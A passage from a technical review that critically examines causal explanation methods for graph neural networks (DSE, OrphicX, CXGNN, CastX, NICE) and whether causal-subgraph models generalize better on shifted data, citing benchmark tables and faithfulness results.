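A test of the new measure on GSAT compared explanations containing the top 30% of edges with explanations containing the top 90%. The older measure, which deletes edges at random, gave 18 and 21, so the larger explanations scored slightly better. The new measure gave 54 for the smaller explanations and 34 for the larger ones. It also deletes edges, so the altered graphs can still be unrealistic.

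### Completing the graph before testing it

Wu and colleagues wanted to replace the bare house with full graphs that contain the house. Their method, "deconfounded subgraph evaluation" (DSE), is based on a causal diagram.

In the diagram, the explanation R influences the model's prediction Y. A variable D, for distribution shift, influences both:

R → Y, with D → R and D → Y.

D is a confounder, so the association between R and Y mixes the effect of R with that of D. Nobody can measure D, which rules out a direct correction. Wu and colleagues therefore add a surrogate R\*, a full graph that contains R and resembles the data:

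R → R\* → Y, with D → R and D → Y.

This arrangement permits a front-door adjustment. The method works when a cause affects the outcome only through an intermediate variable that we can measure and that the confounder doesn't influence. The formula is

P(Y | do(R = r)) = Σ P(r\* | r) × [ Σ P(Y | r\*, r′) P(r′) ],

where the outer sum covers the full graphs r\* that could complete r, and the inner sum covers all possible subgraphs r′. A GNN's output depends only on the graph it receives, so P(Y | r\*, r′) is the same for every r′, and the inner sum is just the model's output for r\*. The formula then reduces to three steps: complete the explanation in many plausible ways, run the model on each result, and average the outputs.

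A second neural network generates the completed graphs. In one example, the explanation for a sentence with negative sentiment included the word "weak" and a link between "n't" and "funny". The model gave this explanation a score of 0.385 on its own, but an average score of 0.913 over 50 completed graphs.

Wu and colleagues also ranked six explainers by DSE and compared this ranking with one based on how precisely each explainer found the planted motif. On the graphs with tree bases, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943, compared with 0.011 when simple deletion was used instead of DSE. On sentences, where 70 volunteers supplied the reference ranking, the improvement was smaller, from 0.657 with deletion to 0.714 with DSE.

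The weakest assumption is that D doesn't influence the surrogates. Wu and colleagues define D as a combination of the training data, the GNN's weights and the explainer. The generator is trained on the same data, so D does influence the graphs it produces. It is also doubtful that D confounds anything once training has ended, because the weights are then fixed and 0.21 is exactly what the model outputs for the bare house. DSE is better understood as evaluating more realistic graphs than as removing a bias from the original result.

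How realistic the completed graphs are depends on the generator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can only add edges between nodes already in the explanation, so it can't attach a new tree to a five-node house. For the correct motifs, completion raised the average score from 0.438 to 0.603, far below the 0.958 for the original graphs.

### Intervening on hidden factors

Lin, Lan and colleagues, in *OrphicX*, avoid cutting the graph by intervening on a compressed description of it. Their explainer has an encoder that turns each node into 16 numbers. It reserves three of them as causal factors, Z₁, and treats the others as spurious factors, Z₂. A decoder reconstructs the graph's edges from both sets. The diagram is

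Z₁ → A ← Z₂, A → Y ← X,

where A is the pattern of edges, X the node features and Y the GNN's prediction. Lin and colleagues treat X as a confounder, since node features can affect both the edges and the prediction. In a molecule, for example, the elements present limit which bonds are possible. Unlike D in the previous method, X is in the data, so they can use a backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(Z₁)) = Σ P(Y | Z₁, X) P(X).

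The sum covers sets of node features and weights each by how common it is overall, rather than alongside that value of Z₁. Training maximizes the influence of Z₁ on the prediction. A decoder then turns Z₁ into edge scores, and the high-scoring edges form the explanation.

All this assumes that the 16 numbers separate causal factors from spurious ones. Lin and colleagues state that causal explanations are possible if the hidden factors can separate the two, but training doesn't guarantee this separation. Each of the three reserved numbers could describe a mixture of the house and the tree, in which case changing it would alter both.

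The adjustment also creates unrealistic graphs, because X, Z₁ and Z₂ can come from different graphs. With molecules, it can put the atoms of one compound on the bonds of another, so a hydrogen atom could have four bonds. Lin and colleagues evaluate the explanations by giving the GNN the subgraph alone and checking whether it predicts the same label, which has the same problem as the bare house.

### Nodes and edges as causal variables

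Behnam and Wang (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, use the graph itself as the causal diagram. Their method, CXGNN, works as follows:

1. Choose a reference node. The variables are its label and the labels of all nodes within a certain distance, plus a hidden random influence for each node and edge.
2. Train small neural networks to reproduce the reference node's label from these influences. Together they form a neural causal model, a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks.
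3. Use this model to estimate the effect of setting each nearby node, and compute a score for the reference node.
4. Repeat this for every node, and return the neighborhood of the node with the highest score.

On graphs with a house attached to a tree, CXGNN returned exactly the right subgraph 99.4% of the time, compared with 1.4% for OrphicX.

The comparison is much less impressive than it looks because CXGNN is trained on the answer it has to find. Behnam and Wang labeled each node in these graphs 1 if it belonged to the correct explanation and 0 if it didn't, and CXGNN trains on those labels. The published algorithm also never runs the GNN on an altered graph, so it provides little evidence about what the GNN relies on.

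CXGNN's weakest assumption is that the edges of a graph are causal links. A bond between carbon and nitrogen joins the two atoms, but it doesn't mean that the carbon's label causes the nitrogen's. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that the joint distribution of graphs and labels isn't enough to determine causal structure, and CXGNN assumes that structure instead.

*CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues) treats the removal of an edge like a medical treatment and measures its average effect on a group. The method implies a simple causal diagram, not drawn in the paper, with an arrow from the presence of an edge to the GNN's output.

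1. Make variants of the input graph by adding or removing random edges, while keeping it connected and roughly preserving how many neighbors its nodes have. These variants are the control group.
2. Remove the edge in question from each variant to create the treatment group.
3. Compare how strongly the two groups support the original prediction.
4. Repeatedly remove edges with little average effect, using a policy learned through trial and error.
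5. Test each remaining edge by pooling the results of both groups, shuffling them and splitting them in two many times. Keep the edge if fewer than 10% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Removing one carbon–carbon bond from a mutagenic molecule had an effect of 0.35. But the average effect over the group was 0.03, and half of the shuffles gave a difference at least that large, so CastX discarded the bond. It kept the two nitro groups.

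A trained GNN has no random error for averaging to remove, and 0.35 is the actual effect of removing that bond from that molecule. This is a reason to doubt Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the single-molecule result was misleading. The group average describes how the model behaves on similar graphs, which is useful if the variants represent the molecules the model will be used on.

This is the weakest assumption in CastX. The variants are random edits of one graph, not other molecules, and preserving the number of neighbors doesn't ensure that a graph is chemically possible. The statistical test can't correct this. It can show that the average effect across the variants is unlikely to be zero, but the user chooses how many variants to generate, and with enough of them even a tiny effect will pass the test.

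Averaging over a group also brought only a small gain. When only the top 20% of edges remained, the GNN's prediction for molecules stayed the same 99% of the time with CastX and 96% with a version that used single-graph effects.

### Replacing messages with noise

Many explainers never delete an edge outright. GNNExplainer, for example, multiplies each edge's messages by the edge's weight. *NICE* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this multiplication changes more than the information in the messages.

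A message is a list of numbers, and a weight of 0.5 halves each of them. The next round builds its messages from these smaller ones and shrinks them again, so the difference from normal operation grows with each round. Luo and colleagues found this difference even when they used the correct explanation to set the weights, so better explanations wouldn't remove it.

They replace a message m with

√ρ × m + √(1 − ρ) × ε,

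where ρ is the edge's weight and ε is noise with the same length as m and a random direction. The expected squared length is ρ|m|² + (1 − ρ)|m|² = |m|², so the messages keep their size on average. With ρ = 1 the message is intact, and with ρ = 0 it is pure noise. The explainer looks for a small set of edges whose restoration brings back the original prediction. It repeats each test with fresh noise, 16 times by default, and penalizes edges that restore the prediction only some of the time.

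Luo and colleagues compared masking with noise on a task that involves counting rings in molecules. On a normalized scale, masking according to the correct explanation reduced support for the prediction by 0.57, while noise reduced it by 0.02. This is good evidence that noise disturbs the model less.

However, it isn't evidence that noise identifies the right edges. With randomly chosen edges instead of the correct explanation, the losses were 0.59 for masking and 0.04 for noise. On a second task about rings, noise gave a loss of 0.14 for the correct explanation and 0.13 for a random one. Under noise, the model's prediction held up almost equally well whichever edges were left intact, so we can infer little about those edges from this result.

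The full method found known explanations better than earlier methods did. On that second task, it scored 84 for ranking the correct edges above the others, compared with 71 for the best competitor and 50 for chance. Still, the noise doesn't correspond to any change in a molecule. No real atom sends a message in a random direction, and keeping the message's length normal doesn't make it similar to the messages the network was trained on.

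### Changing the input and changing the molecule

We can always intervene on a GNN's input, because the model will produce an output even for a chemically impossible molecule, such as one with a carbon atom that has seven bonds. The difficulty is choosing graphs whose outputs we can use to answer the question.

Changing a molecule is harder than editing its graph, and some edits to the graph have no counterpart in chemistry. A chemist can't delete a nitro group and leave the rest of the molecule unchanged, because something has to take its place. Replacing it with a hydrogen atom gives a different compound than replacing it with a methyl group, and one compound might cause mutations while the other does not. The effect of removing the nitro group is therefore undefined unless we specify the replacement.

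In a social network, deleting the edge between two accounts could mean that one user blocked the other, that the platform separated them, or that they never met. Other users might also react by changing their own connections, and nobody can hold those fixed in the real network as they can when editing the graph.

DSE, OrphicX, CastX and NICE all intervene on graphs or on numbers inside a neural network. Their results can support claims about the GNN, but not about what causes mutations. CastX's selection of nitro groups is chemically convincing because earlier laboratory research linked them to mutations.

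The two kinds of intervention coincide when the altered graph describes something that exists and has a known label. Suppose a laboratory has tested two compounds that are identical except that one has a nitro group where the other has a hydrogen atom. A chemist can then compare the two compounds' test results, and also the model's predictions for them. One pair covers only one replacement at one position, so a claim about nitro groups in general would need many such pairs.

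## Do models built on causal subgraphs predict better on shifted data?

Models built on causal subgraphs sometimes predict better on shifted data, but the gains vary widely between datasets and often have possible explanations other than the causal subgraph. Researchers usually train an ordinary GNN (ERM) and a subgraph-based model on the same graphs, then compare their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is their accuracy on graphs that differ systematically from the training data.

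If the subgraph-based model scores higher, there are three possible reasons:

- *Causal selection:* the extractor found C, so the model stopped relying on the shortcut.
- *Data augmentation:* the method trained on more varied graphs, such as recombined ones. This can help even if the extractor selects the wrong part.
- *Regularization:* dropping parts of the input kept the model from fitting accidents of the training data, and it hardly mattered which parts.

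Only causal selection would justify presenting the subgraph to a chemist as the cause of the label.

### DIR's results in 2022

The oldest results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include some useful checks. Wu and colleagues tested DIR on versions of Spurious-Motif with shortcuts of different strengths, including the 90% version described earlier. The test graphs have no shortcut and average 89 nodes, compared with 25 in the training graphs. The table gives accuracy on the test graphs.

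| Method | No shortcut | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0% | 39.7% | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| SAG Pool | 45.2% | 43.8% | 40.5% | 33.6% |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.9% | 43.8% | 42.7% | 37.1% |
| DIR | 47.0% | 45.5% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

With the strongest shortcut, ERM does no better than guessing, and DIR is 6.3 points ahead. But DIR is also 4.0 points ahead when there is no shortcut, so up to about two-thirds of the 6.3-point lead may come from something other than removing the shortcut.

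Selecting the motif could also help a model cope with larger bases, which would explain a lead even without a shortcut, but most of the edges DIR ranked highest were outside the motif. On average, 26% of its top five edges belonged to the motif when there was no shortcut, and 19% did at a shortcut strength of 90%. Picking edges at random would give about 5% for a six-edge house in a test graph of average size, or 17% in a training graph. DIR's selections are therefore better than chance on graphs like the test graphs.

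SAG Pool keeps the nodes it scores as most important but doesn't recombine graphs, so it helps separate the effect of selection from that of recombination. With no shortcut or a weak one, it does about as well as DIR without the variance term, so selection of some kind may be enough for the gain there. At 90%, SAG Pool falls to the level of ERM while both versions of DIR stay above it. This suggests that recombination helps against strong shortcuts, although SAG Pool's results vary a lot between runs in the other three columns.

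At 90%, DIR without the variance term keeps 3.5 of the 6.3 points, which Wu and colleagues attribute to data augmentation. But this version still has an extractor and still trains the model to predict well with every remainder, so the comparison shows what the variance term adds without separating causal selection from augmentation. Giving DIR a random subgraph of the same size and recombining that would separate them better.

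On real data, DIR's lead is smaller. On molecules labeled by whether they inhibit HIV, DIR scored 77.1 and ERM scored 76.2. These scores are ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random inhibitor above a random non-inhibitor, as a percentage. The gap of 0.9 is smaller than ERM's reported error of 1.1. DIR kept 80% of each molecule's edges, so it removed very little. Without the variance term, it scored 76.1, slightly below ERM.

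The strongest evidence against causal selection as the source of DIR's gain comes from its other classifier, which receives only the edges that the extractor rejects as non-causal. On a dataset of graphs made from images of handwritten digits, with noise added to the test images, ERM reached 12.7% accuracy and DIR reached 20.4%. The classifier that receives the rejected edges, a fifth of the total, reached 17.1%. More than half of DIR's gain over ERM therefore appears even when the model predicts from the rejected edges. This part of the gain probably comes from training the GNN that encodes both the selected and the rejected edges.

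### CIGA and inferred environments in later tests

In *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a generator that makes graphs from 25 kinds of subgraph and controls how often a spurious part appears with a cause. The test graphs don't have this association. The first row of the table gives the probability that the spurious part appears with its cause in training.

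| Method | 5% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.2% | 28.9% | 25.9% | 24.4% | 23.2% | 22.6% |
| DIR | 38.5% | 32.6% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| CIGA | 45.2% | 40.5% | 26.1% | 24.7% | 23.1% | 19.8% |
| DisC | 41.3% | 40.0% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 33.5% | 23.6% |

The results in the last column are consistent with identifiability theory. If the spurious part always accompanies the cause, nothing in the data distinguishes them, and no method does much better than ERM.

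CIGA's results in the other columns are harder to explain. It leads by 11 points at 5% and by almost nothing from 40% upward. If it worked by removing shortcuts, its lead should be small for weak shortcuts and grow as they get stronger. DisC, which assumes that the spurious part is easier to learn, keeps a lead of about 10 points up to 80%.

Gao and colleagues found no clear advantage for the causal methods in data without spurious associations. CIGA scored below ERM at all three noise levels, by as much as 8.7 points, and in every test that varied the size of the spurious part. A chemist who doesn't know whether a dataset contains a shortcut could therefore lose accuracy by choosing CIGA.

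*Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* compares more methods on tests from *GOOD* (2022), a benchmark for graph models on shifted data. The test data has new kinds of base graphs or different graph sizes in the motif tests, new colors in the handwritten digit test, and new scaffolds or sizes in the HIV molecule tests. The HIV columns again show ROC-AUC, and the others show accuracy.

| Method | Motifs, new bases | Motifs, sizes | Digits, colors | HIV, scaffolds | HIV, sizes |
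|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.9 | 46.6 | 26.6 | 69.6 | 59.2 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 64.9 | 54.5 | 29.6 | 70.2 | 59.9 |
| DIR | 64.4 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 68.4 | 57.7 |
| GREA | 59.9 | 47.4 | 22.1 | 72.0 | 60.1 |
| CIGA | 67.8 | 51.9 | 25.1 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GIL | 65.3 | 54.7 | 31.8 | 68.6 | 61.0 |
| MoleOOD | – | – | – | 69.4 | 58.6 |
| DisC | 65.1 | 42.2 | 23.5 | 58.9 | 49.3 |

CIGA scores higher than ERM in three of the five columns, and DIR does in only one. DisC did well on the synthetic graphs of Gao and colleagues but scores about 10 points below ERM on both HIV tests. Many of the other gaps on HIV are one or two points, which is within the variation between runs.

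Inferring the missing environments doesn't reliably help either. MoleOOD scores slightly below ERM on both HIV tests. GIL scores above ERM in four columns here, but in Qiu and colleagues' comparison it scores below ERM on 10 of 13 tests, including all six drug-activity tests, and DIR scores below ERM on 12.

These two comparisons also give different results for DIR. On motifs with new bases, it scores 64.4% in one and 40.0% in the other, while ERM's scores differ by only three points. DIR therefore beats ERM by 3 points in the first comparison and loses to it by 24 in the second. On HIV, the two papers report identical scores and standard deviations for ERM, invariant risk minimization and DIR. These figures almost certainly come from the same runs, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

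Both comparisons come from papers that introduce a new method, and a method's designers have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune ERM. *GOOD* reduces this problem by listing the settings tried and chosen for every algorithm on every dataset. For images, a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested many methods under the same conditions and found none that systematically beat ERM, according to Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024).

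### Large gains without a test of invariance

Reported gains are larger for more recent methods. Qiu and colleagues' method, IDG, looks for subgraphs with large norms and beats ERM on all 13 of their tests. Its lead ranges from 1.2 points on a drug-activity test to 27.5 points on colored digits.

On colored digits, Qiu and colleagues got these results with and without the norm term:

| Version | Accuracy |
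|---|---|
| ERM | 27.8% |
| ERM with the norm term | 27.3% |
| IDG without the norm term | 49.6% |
| IDG | 55.3% |

Adding the norm term to ERM didn't help, while an extractor without the term produced 21.8 of the 27.5 points. That extractor has no information about environments and doesn't recombine graphs, so data augmentation can't explain the 21.8 points. The remaining explanations are regularization and causal selection. If the extractor did select causes, it did so without a training objective that tested for invariance.

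OOD accuracy and correct selection are only loosely connected in the motif data. When graph size changed, IDG reached 73% accuracy and ERM 53%. But IDG missed 70% of the motif's edges, and only 34% of the edges it selected belonged to the motif, so anyone who took the selected subgraph for the cause would be wrong about most of it. The motif edges it did select could still have helped it predict, since a fragment may be enough to recognize a motif.

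### Training with the correct subgraph

In all these experiments, a method could fail because it didn't find C or because C wasn't useful. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, avoid this ambiguity by telling the model which nodes are causal. They used four datasets:

- Triangle and Pentagon are synthetic, with 750 graphs each. Half of the graphs contain the motif. In the other half, the program broke every motif by deleting one edge from it.
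- Fluoride Carbonyl has 1,946 molecules. The causal subgraph combines a fluoride atom with a carbonyl group.
- MUTAG here has 4,592 molecules, and the causal subgraphs are structures that chemists associate with mutagenicity.

They split each dataset into quarters by a property such as molecular weight or the number of motifs, trained on one quarter and tested on the other three. One GNN trained normally, while another had an extra penalty:

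loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ aᵥgᵥ².

Here aᵥ is 1 if node v is outside the causal subgraph and 0 if it is inside. The gradient gᵥ measures how much a small change in the node's features would change the model's output, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model still receives the whole graph, but training makes its output less sensitive to nodes outside the subgraph.

The researchers trained 11,200 models, five for each combination of four architectures, 56 splits and ten kinds of training. One kind of training used no guidance, one used the correct subgraph, and the other eight used subgraphs from different explainers.

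They report results as the Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS). If A is OOD accuracy, averaged over the labels so that a common label doesn't dominate, then

EGS = (A with guidance − A without guidance) / A without guidance × 100%.

An increase from 80% to 84%, for example, is an EGS of 5%. With the correct subgraphs and an architecture called GAT, the scores were:

| Dataset and property | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
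|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, number of motifs | 3.59% | 3.41% | 3.06% | 10.58% |
| Triangle, motif size | 8.70% | 3.55% | 4.47% | 6.43% |
| Pentagon, number of motifs | 1.42% | 3.35% | 4.55% | 7.76% |
| Pentagon, motif size | 4.06% | 2.37% | 0.58% | 1.16% |
| Fluoride Carbonyl, weight | 0.49% | 0.70% | 3.27% | 5.04% |
| Fluoride Carbonyl, rotatable bonds | 0.33% | 1.00% | 1.72% | 2.40% |
| MUTAG, weight | 10.35% | 5.95% | 2.73% | 7.22% |
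| MUTAG, rotatable bonds | 3.97% | 4.62% | 3.72% | 0.01% |

All 32 scores are positive, and half are below 3.5%. But Zhang and colleagues report only the largest gain across the three remaining quarters, so a typical gain is smaller than these scores. If guidance had no effect and the three gains varied independently around zero, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight, and 28 of the 32 scores would be positive on average. The average over the three quarters would have been more useful to a chemist, who can't choose the shift on which the model does best.

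Three of the four architectures compared did not lose accuracy, but GIN did on two of the Fluoride Carbonyl splits. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the expert annotations may be incomplete, or that the guidance may interfere with structural patterns that GIN relies on.

The conditions were also favorable to causal guidance. Zhang and colleagues removed every molecule whose label didn't match the presence or absence of a causal subgraph, so the known causes determined all the remaining labels. Most gains were still only a few percent. This suggests that finding the causal subgraph C perfectly would often improve predictions only modestly under shifts like these, where the molecules differ in weight or flexibility but no shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

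Regularization could also account for some of the gain, since the penalty limits how strongly parts of the input affect the model's output. The study did not train any models with randomly chosen nodes as guidance, which would have measured this directly, but the explainers' subgraphs are a partial substitute. On MUTAG, most of them improved accuracy when molecular weight changed, but by much less than the correct subgraphs did, so it seems to matter which nodes the penalty covers.

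### Can OOD accuracy grade an explainer?

Zhang and colleagues propose EGS as a way to rank explainers when nobody knows the correct subgraph. If an explanation contains the causes, they reason, a model that concentrates on it should do better on shifted data. They test an explainer in four steps:

1. Run it on an ordinary GNN and keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph.
2. Find the connected piece that occurs most often among these nodes. It must have at least three nodes in synthetic graphs and two in molecules.
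3. Mark every occurrence of this piece as important.
4. Train a new GNN with the penalty on all unmarked nodes, and compute the EGS.

On Triangle, many of the eight explainers scored exactly zero. The most common piece was often three nodes in a line, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. Step 3 then marks every node as important, so the penalty applies to none, and the new GNN trains just like the ordinary one. Because the zeros come from this procedure, they are weak evidence about the explainers. Saliency and PGExplainer had positive scores on three of the four splits when the number of motifs changed.

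Reducing an explainer's output to one piece is also a problem for MUTAG, where several structures are considered causes. If an explainer correctly selected one structure in some molecules and another in the rest, only the more frequent one would count.

Negative scores are hard to interpret too. Input×Gradient, another of the explainers, lowered accuracy on two MUTAG splits. It may have selected the wrong nodes, or it may have correctly shown that the ordinary GNN relied on a shortcut. A faithful explanation of a bad model can get a low EGS, just as it can get a low score for matching a planted motif.

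### When all features predict better

The most direct challenge to the case for causal prediction comes from data in tables, where each column is a named feature. Nastl and Hardt collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has several domains, such as states or groups of patients, so a model can be trained on some and tested on others.

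They sorted the features using existing research. For example, the "causal" features for diabetes include education and past smoking. The "arguably causal" set also includes obesity, which may be both a cause and a consequence of diabetes or its treatment. High blood pressure is "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained many kinds of models on each set, about 42,000 models in the main experiments.

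In all 16 tasks, the models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new domains, within the margin of error. Causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. The drop in accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks, and with causal features in only one, hospital mortality. In that task, the model with causal features predicted the more common outcome for everyone, which can keep accuracy stable without making the model useful.

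Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where such features were available. Methods designed to find invariant features, including invariant risk minimization, did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction to six tasks, and it found causes in only one.

The amount of information in the feature sets partly explains this result. In two hospital tasks, the causal set had only 5 of 7,491 features. Nastl and Hardt included only features they were nearly certain were causes, so the set probably left out real causes. But the wider, arguably causal sets didn't predict better than all features either. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random sets of features per task. Only a few did significantly better than all features, all in a task about students' answers. Those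 sets all lacked the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a student answers correctly.

Nastl and Hardt conclude that data like theirs probably don't meet the theory's assumptions, not that the theory is wrong. They also offer a reason why using all the features might work. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the most accurate rule is the same in every domain, and a model with all the features can approximate it best.

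These findings don't necessarily transfer to graphs. Zhang and colleagues found gains from causal guidance, but their models could still use the whole graph, and they had removed the molecules that the known causes didn't explain. Nastl and Hardt removed all but the causal features and kept the difficult cases. An extractor that discards S is closer to Nastl and Hardt's experiment, and real molecules also include cases that no known causal group explains.

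### Were the causal features really stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at three of the tasks where causal features did worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classified as causal, such as place of birth in a task about income, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most. For many non-causal features, that relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that unobserved variables interfered, so the experiment didn't test the theory under its own assumptions.

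This defends the theory, but it doesn't much help someone choosing features. If a supposed cause turns out to be unstable, one can always say afterwards that it was misclassified or confounded, but a chemist has to choose a subgraph before the new data arrive.

Machlanski and colleagues also give an example in which the causal predictor wins. The outcome is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in the training data. Their label for r is "non-causal", although the equation makes y depend on it. If s is still 1 in the test data, the model with all features does better. If s is −1, the causal model does.

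The example also shows how large the shift must be. Suppose x and r are independent, and b·r and the noise each have variance 1. The mean squared error is then (1 − s)² + 1 for the model with all features and s² + 1 for the causal model.

| s in the test data | Error with all features | Error with x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

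The causal model predicts better only when the influence of the other features has fallen by more than half. In the two-piece graphs, too, the shortcut remained the better predictor after a small shift. Nastl and Hardt also ran synthetic experiments, in which causal features predicted better only under strong shifts.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute poor predictions on shifted data to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between environments. In their main example, y rises with x within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that y falls as x rises. A model trained with invariant risk minimization makes a similar error. Adding a feature that is informative about the confounder improves predictions in new environments, even if that feature doesn't cause y.

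For graphs, this is an argument against always throwing away S. In the earlier example of laboratories with different, unrecorded doses, a scaffold that one laboratory favors is a clue to the dose, and an extractor that removes the scaffold removes that clue. But the clue is only useful if the laboratory keeps using that scaffold and that dose.

### A few labels from the new data

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant methods often lose to ERM on realistic benchmarks. The available data usually don't identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict poorly in the target domain.

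They propose using a few labeled examples from the new environment to choose between candidate sets of features. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer for a new group of patients. Using only the causes of the disease is safe, but adding a symptom would improve the model if the symptom's relation to the disease is the same in the original and new groups. Nobody knows in advance whether it is, so both sets of features are candidates.

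Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that choosing reliably between two candidates takes on the order of 1/Δ new labels, where Δ is the gap between their squared errors. Ignoring constant factors, a gap of 0.1 requires about ten labels and a gap of 0.01 about a hundred. Even unlimited data from the old environment can't replace the new labels. Large shifts tend to produce large gaps, so causal knowledge is easiest to use when the data have changed a lot.

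Learning a predictor with d features to within an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε new labels without causal knowledge, but only on the order of d with suitable candidates. For 50 features and an error of 0.01, that is 50 labels instead of 5,000, again ignoring constants.

The theorem covers fixed lists of features, not subgraphs that a GNN extracts. The same approach would still be practical for a chemist with a new family of molecules, who could test a few dozen in the laboratory and compare how well a causal-subgraph model and an ERM model predict the results.

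## Does a model that shows the causal subgraph rely on it alone?

A self-explainable GNN can highlight exactly the right subgraph and still use other parts of the graph to make its prediction. For example, it might highlight the house in every graph while the tree base also affects its output, so its predictions could fail when the bases change.

### Why finding the house is not enough

In their 2025 paper on faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues prove that finding C doesn't make a model invariant. Even if the extractor always returns exactly C, a change to S may alter the model's output. An environment that makes this change will then alter the prediction, although C is the same. So the explanation must also be strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the rest of the graph affects the output.

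The argument works only for changes that a new environment could cause. A model's prediction might change when a tree base loses half its edges, but stay the same whether the base is an intact tree, ladder or wheel. Such a model would fail the strict test but still predict reliably wherever the bases are intact.

For models that fall short of perfection, the paper gives a bound. Take the average probability that a model assigns to the correct label, once on familiar data and once on shifted data. The gap between these averages is at most

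k₁ × (errors in the selected structure) + k₂ × (errors in the selected features) + (effect of the rest of the graph),

where each bracket adds the average for familiar data to the average for shifted data. The constants k₁ and k₂ limit how strongly the output can react to a change in structure or features. If the extractor always returns the house with its features intact, only the effect of the rest of the graph remains. Suppose that changing the base moves the model's probabilities by 0.05 on average for familiar graphs and by 0.25 for shifted ones. The gap is then at most 0.3.

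A small gap doesn't imply good predictions, since a model that always gives every label the same probability has no gap. The proof also assumes that each causal subgraph, such as a house, is as common in the shifted data as in the familiar data.

In experiments with three models on three motif datasets, the gap was smaller when explanations scored higher on a combined measure of plausibility and faithfulness. The correlation was −0.83, or −0.74 with accuracy instead of probability. This fits the theory, but there were few comparisons, and a combined score can't show how much of the effect comes from faithfulness.

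### When only the whole graph is faithful

Ordinary GNNs have no extractor, and for many of them strict sufficiency is a useless standard. A GNN is injective if it gives different outputs for any two different graphs. Researchers often aim for injectivity because a model that can't distinguish two graphs can't give them different labels.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that when an injective GNN classifies whole graphs, the only perfectly faithful explanation is the whole graph. Suppose such a GNN gives a molecule a 0.930 probability of being mutagenic, and deleting a hydrogen atom far from the nitro group lowers this to 0.929. An explanation that leaves out the hydrogen is not strictly sufficient. The same argument applies to every other atom and bond. If the GNN classifies single nodes, using L rounds of message passing between neighbors, the perfectly faithful explanation is everything within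 L steps of the node.

Such explanations show nothing about what the GNN has learned, because they would be the same with any other injective weights. The result assumes that the allowed changes only remove parts of the graph and that every change in probability matters, however small. Someone who cares only about the predicted label can ignore the drop from 0.930 to 0.929 and accept a smaller explanation.

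Another solution is to use an extractor, since the part of the graph it discards should not affect the classifier. A small explanation can then be perfectly faithful, as long as no information from the discarded part reaches the classifier.

### How the rest of the graph leaks in

Early tests gave reasons to doubt that self-explainable models rely only on the subgraphs they show. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues, 2023) compared the explanations of several such models with random subgraphs of the same size. One model correctly classified every graph in a dataset where each graph contains either a house or a cycle. It misclassified 59% of the graphs when given only its own explanations, and 50% when given only random subgraphs. The same model did much better on a set of molecules, where using only its explanations changed whether its prediction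 was correct for 7% of the molecules, compared with 20% for random subgraphs.

Bare subgraphs are unfamiliar inputs to the model, so the 59% alone would be weak evidence. But random subgraphs are unfamiliar too, so an explanation should at least outperform them.

Azzolin and colleagues describe four design choices that let information about the rest of the graph reach the classifier:

| Design choice | What happens to a house on a tree | Repair |
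|---|---|---|
| Soft scores | The tree's edges have a weight of 0.1, so weak messages still cross them | Set low scores to exactly 0 |
| Node features from the extractor | The extractor has already passed messages from the tree into the house | Give the classifier the original features |
| Pooling over the whole graph | The tree's nodes contribute to the final prediction | Pool only the explanation's nodes |
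| Long-range connections | An extra node linked to all the others carries information from the tree to the house | Pass messages only between neighbors |

Information that leaks through low weights can still affect the prediction. Suppose every node has the number 1, and the model multiplies each number by the node's relevance score before adding them up. The five nodes of the house each score 1, and the nodes of the base each score 0.1. The total is 6.5 for a base with 15 nodes and 7.5 for one with 25. If trees are usually smaller than ladders, this total helps to distinguish them, and the next layer can multiply the difference by ten.

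Removing the tree completely isn't enough if the classifier receives node features from the extractor, because those features already contain information about the tree, as GREA's vectors do.

GSAT and LECI both use soft scores and pool over the whole graph. Fixing these features helped LECI a lot on graphs made from colored digits, where the test data had new colors. Faithfulness here is a score from 0 to 100 that combines sufficiency and necessity.

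| Version of LECI | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 48 |
| Low scores set to 0 | 34% | 57 |
| Messages only between neighbors | 46% | 57 |
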